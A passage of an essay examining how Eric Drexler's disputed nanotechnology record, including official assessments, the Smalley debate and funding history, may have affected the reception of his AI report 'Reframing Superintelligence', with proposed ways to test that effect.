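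Beckstead also examined the official assessments. The 2006 US review was inconclusive and identified no specific technical flaw in Drexler's calculations. Britain's Royal Society was more dismissive in 2004, reporting "no evidence of the possibility of such nanoscale machines" in the peer-reviewed literature. But only two pages of its report covered the subject, and they seemed to Beckstead to be about the older assemblers rather than nanofactories. Those pages cited the Drexler–Smalley letters, one paper by Phoenix and Drexler, and the opinion of the Harvard chemist George Whitesides, so anyone who cited the Royal Society as having refuted Drexler was relying partly on his dispute with Smalley.

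The assessment also reports that Drexler and Phoenix thought a version of the technology powerful enough to change society might be possible within a decade, given substantial investment and agreement on how to proceed. The other three interviewees expected it to take longer. More than a decade has passed, and neither the technology nor the investment has materialized. In 2013 the Foresight Institute and the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing had combined revenue of about $816,000, while the 2015 federal budget gave the NNI more than $1.5 billion. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, a profile for people choosing careers, also notes that relatively little money goes into developing the technology.

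Drexler blamed the lack of progress on disagreement about feasibility. Jones thought the cause was the difficulty of the science, and argued that nanoscientists' ordinary experiments were already relevant to the proposals in *Nanosystems*. He estimated that about $150 million over ten years would make the field grow significantly. Spending that sum would have been one way to test which of them was right.

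The proposal therefore remains mostly untested, but that is a weaker defence than it may sound. A forecast that depends on funding can't fail if nobody provides the funding, and Drexler was partly trying to persuade people to provide it. Open Philanthropy gave Drexler's opinions a lot of space, explaining that he had done much of the work in a very small field, and Beckstead disclosed that he and Drexler had been colleagues at FHI. Still, Open Philanthropy treated the subject as an open question when it could have avoided it as an embarrassment. Beckstead left open whether faster progress would be desirable, since the technology could make weapons cheap and plentiful.

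The part of the nanotechnology record most relevant to *Reframing Superintelligence* is how Drexler judged what other people would do, since the chemistry of assemblers has no bearing on AI services. He seems to have expected people to put far more effort into molecular manufacturing than they did. *Reframing Superintelligence* depends on a similar judgment, that people will have little reason to build general agents when services can do the work. A reader could reasonably trust that judgment less because of the nanotechnology record, without taking a position on whether Smalley was right.

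### The comparison that would isolate an effect

To find out whether Drexler's past changed the report's reception, a researcher would have to compare it with similar AI reports by authors who had no such past, most obviously on citations by other researchers and use in policy documents. His report should do worse than the others if the history hurt him, especially among readers in chemistry, physics and science policy, and better if it gave him authority, especially among people concerned with existential risk.

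*AI Governance: A Research Agenda*, which Allan Dafoe published through FHI in 2018, is one possible comparison for Drexler's report. FHI released the two within months of each other, and both were long works with no experiments. But Dafoe's agenda listed questions for other people to take up, and such works attract citations from anyone who starts on one of the questions. Drexler's report also gave little credit to earlier work, so a low citation count could have causes unrelated to the dispute with Smalley. A fair test would need a dozen or more matched reports, and matching them would still take a good deal of judgment.

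Policy documents add another complication because officials may learn of Drexler's ideas through RAND Europe. The researcher would have to separate these cases from those in which officials found the 2019 report on their own.

Drexler's own biography says that the report "has contributed to current approaches in advanced AI development and governance". Citations could support the claim about governance. They would be weaker evidence of influence on AI development, because companies that divide work among many AI systems may have arrived at the idea for practical reasons. Alexander credited Drexler with predicting well, which is different from influencing what the companies did.

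An experiment would separate the causes more clearly. Researchers could give policy analysts the same short summary of the AI services model, tell half of them only that its author had worked at Oxford, and tell the rest that he had also founded molecular nanotechnology and argued with a Nobel laureate over whether it could work. Any difference in how seriously the two groups took the summary would come from knowing that history. But the experiment would measure opinion today, after AI companies have made some of the report's claims look ordinary. Readers in 2019 had much less to go on besides the author's record.
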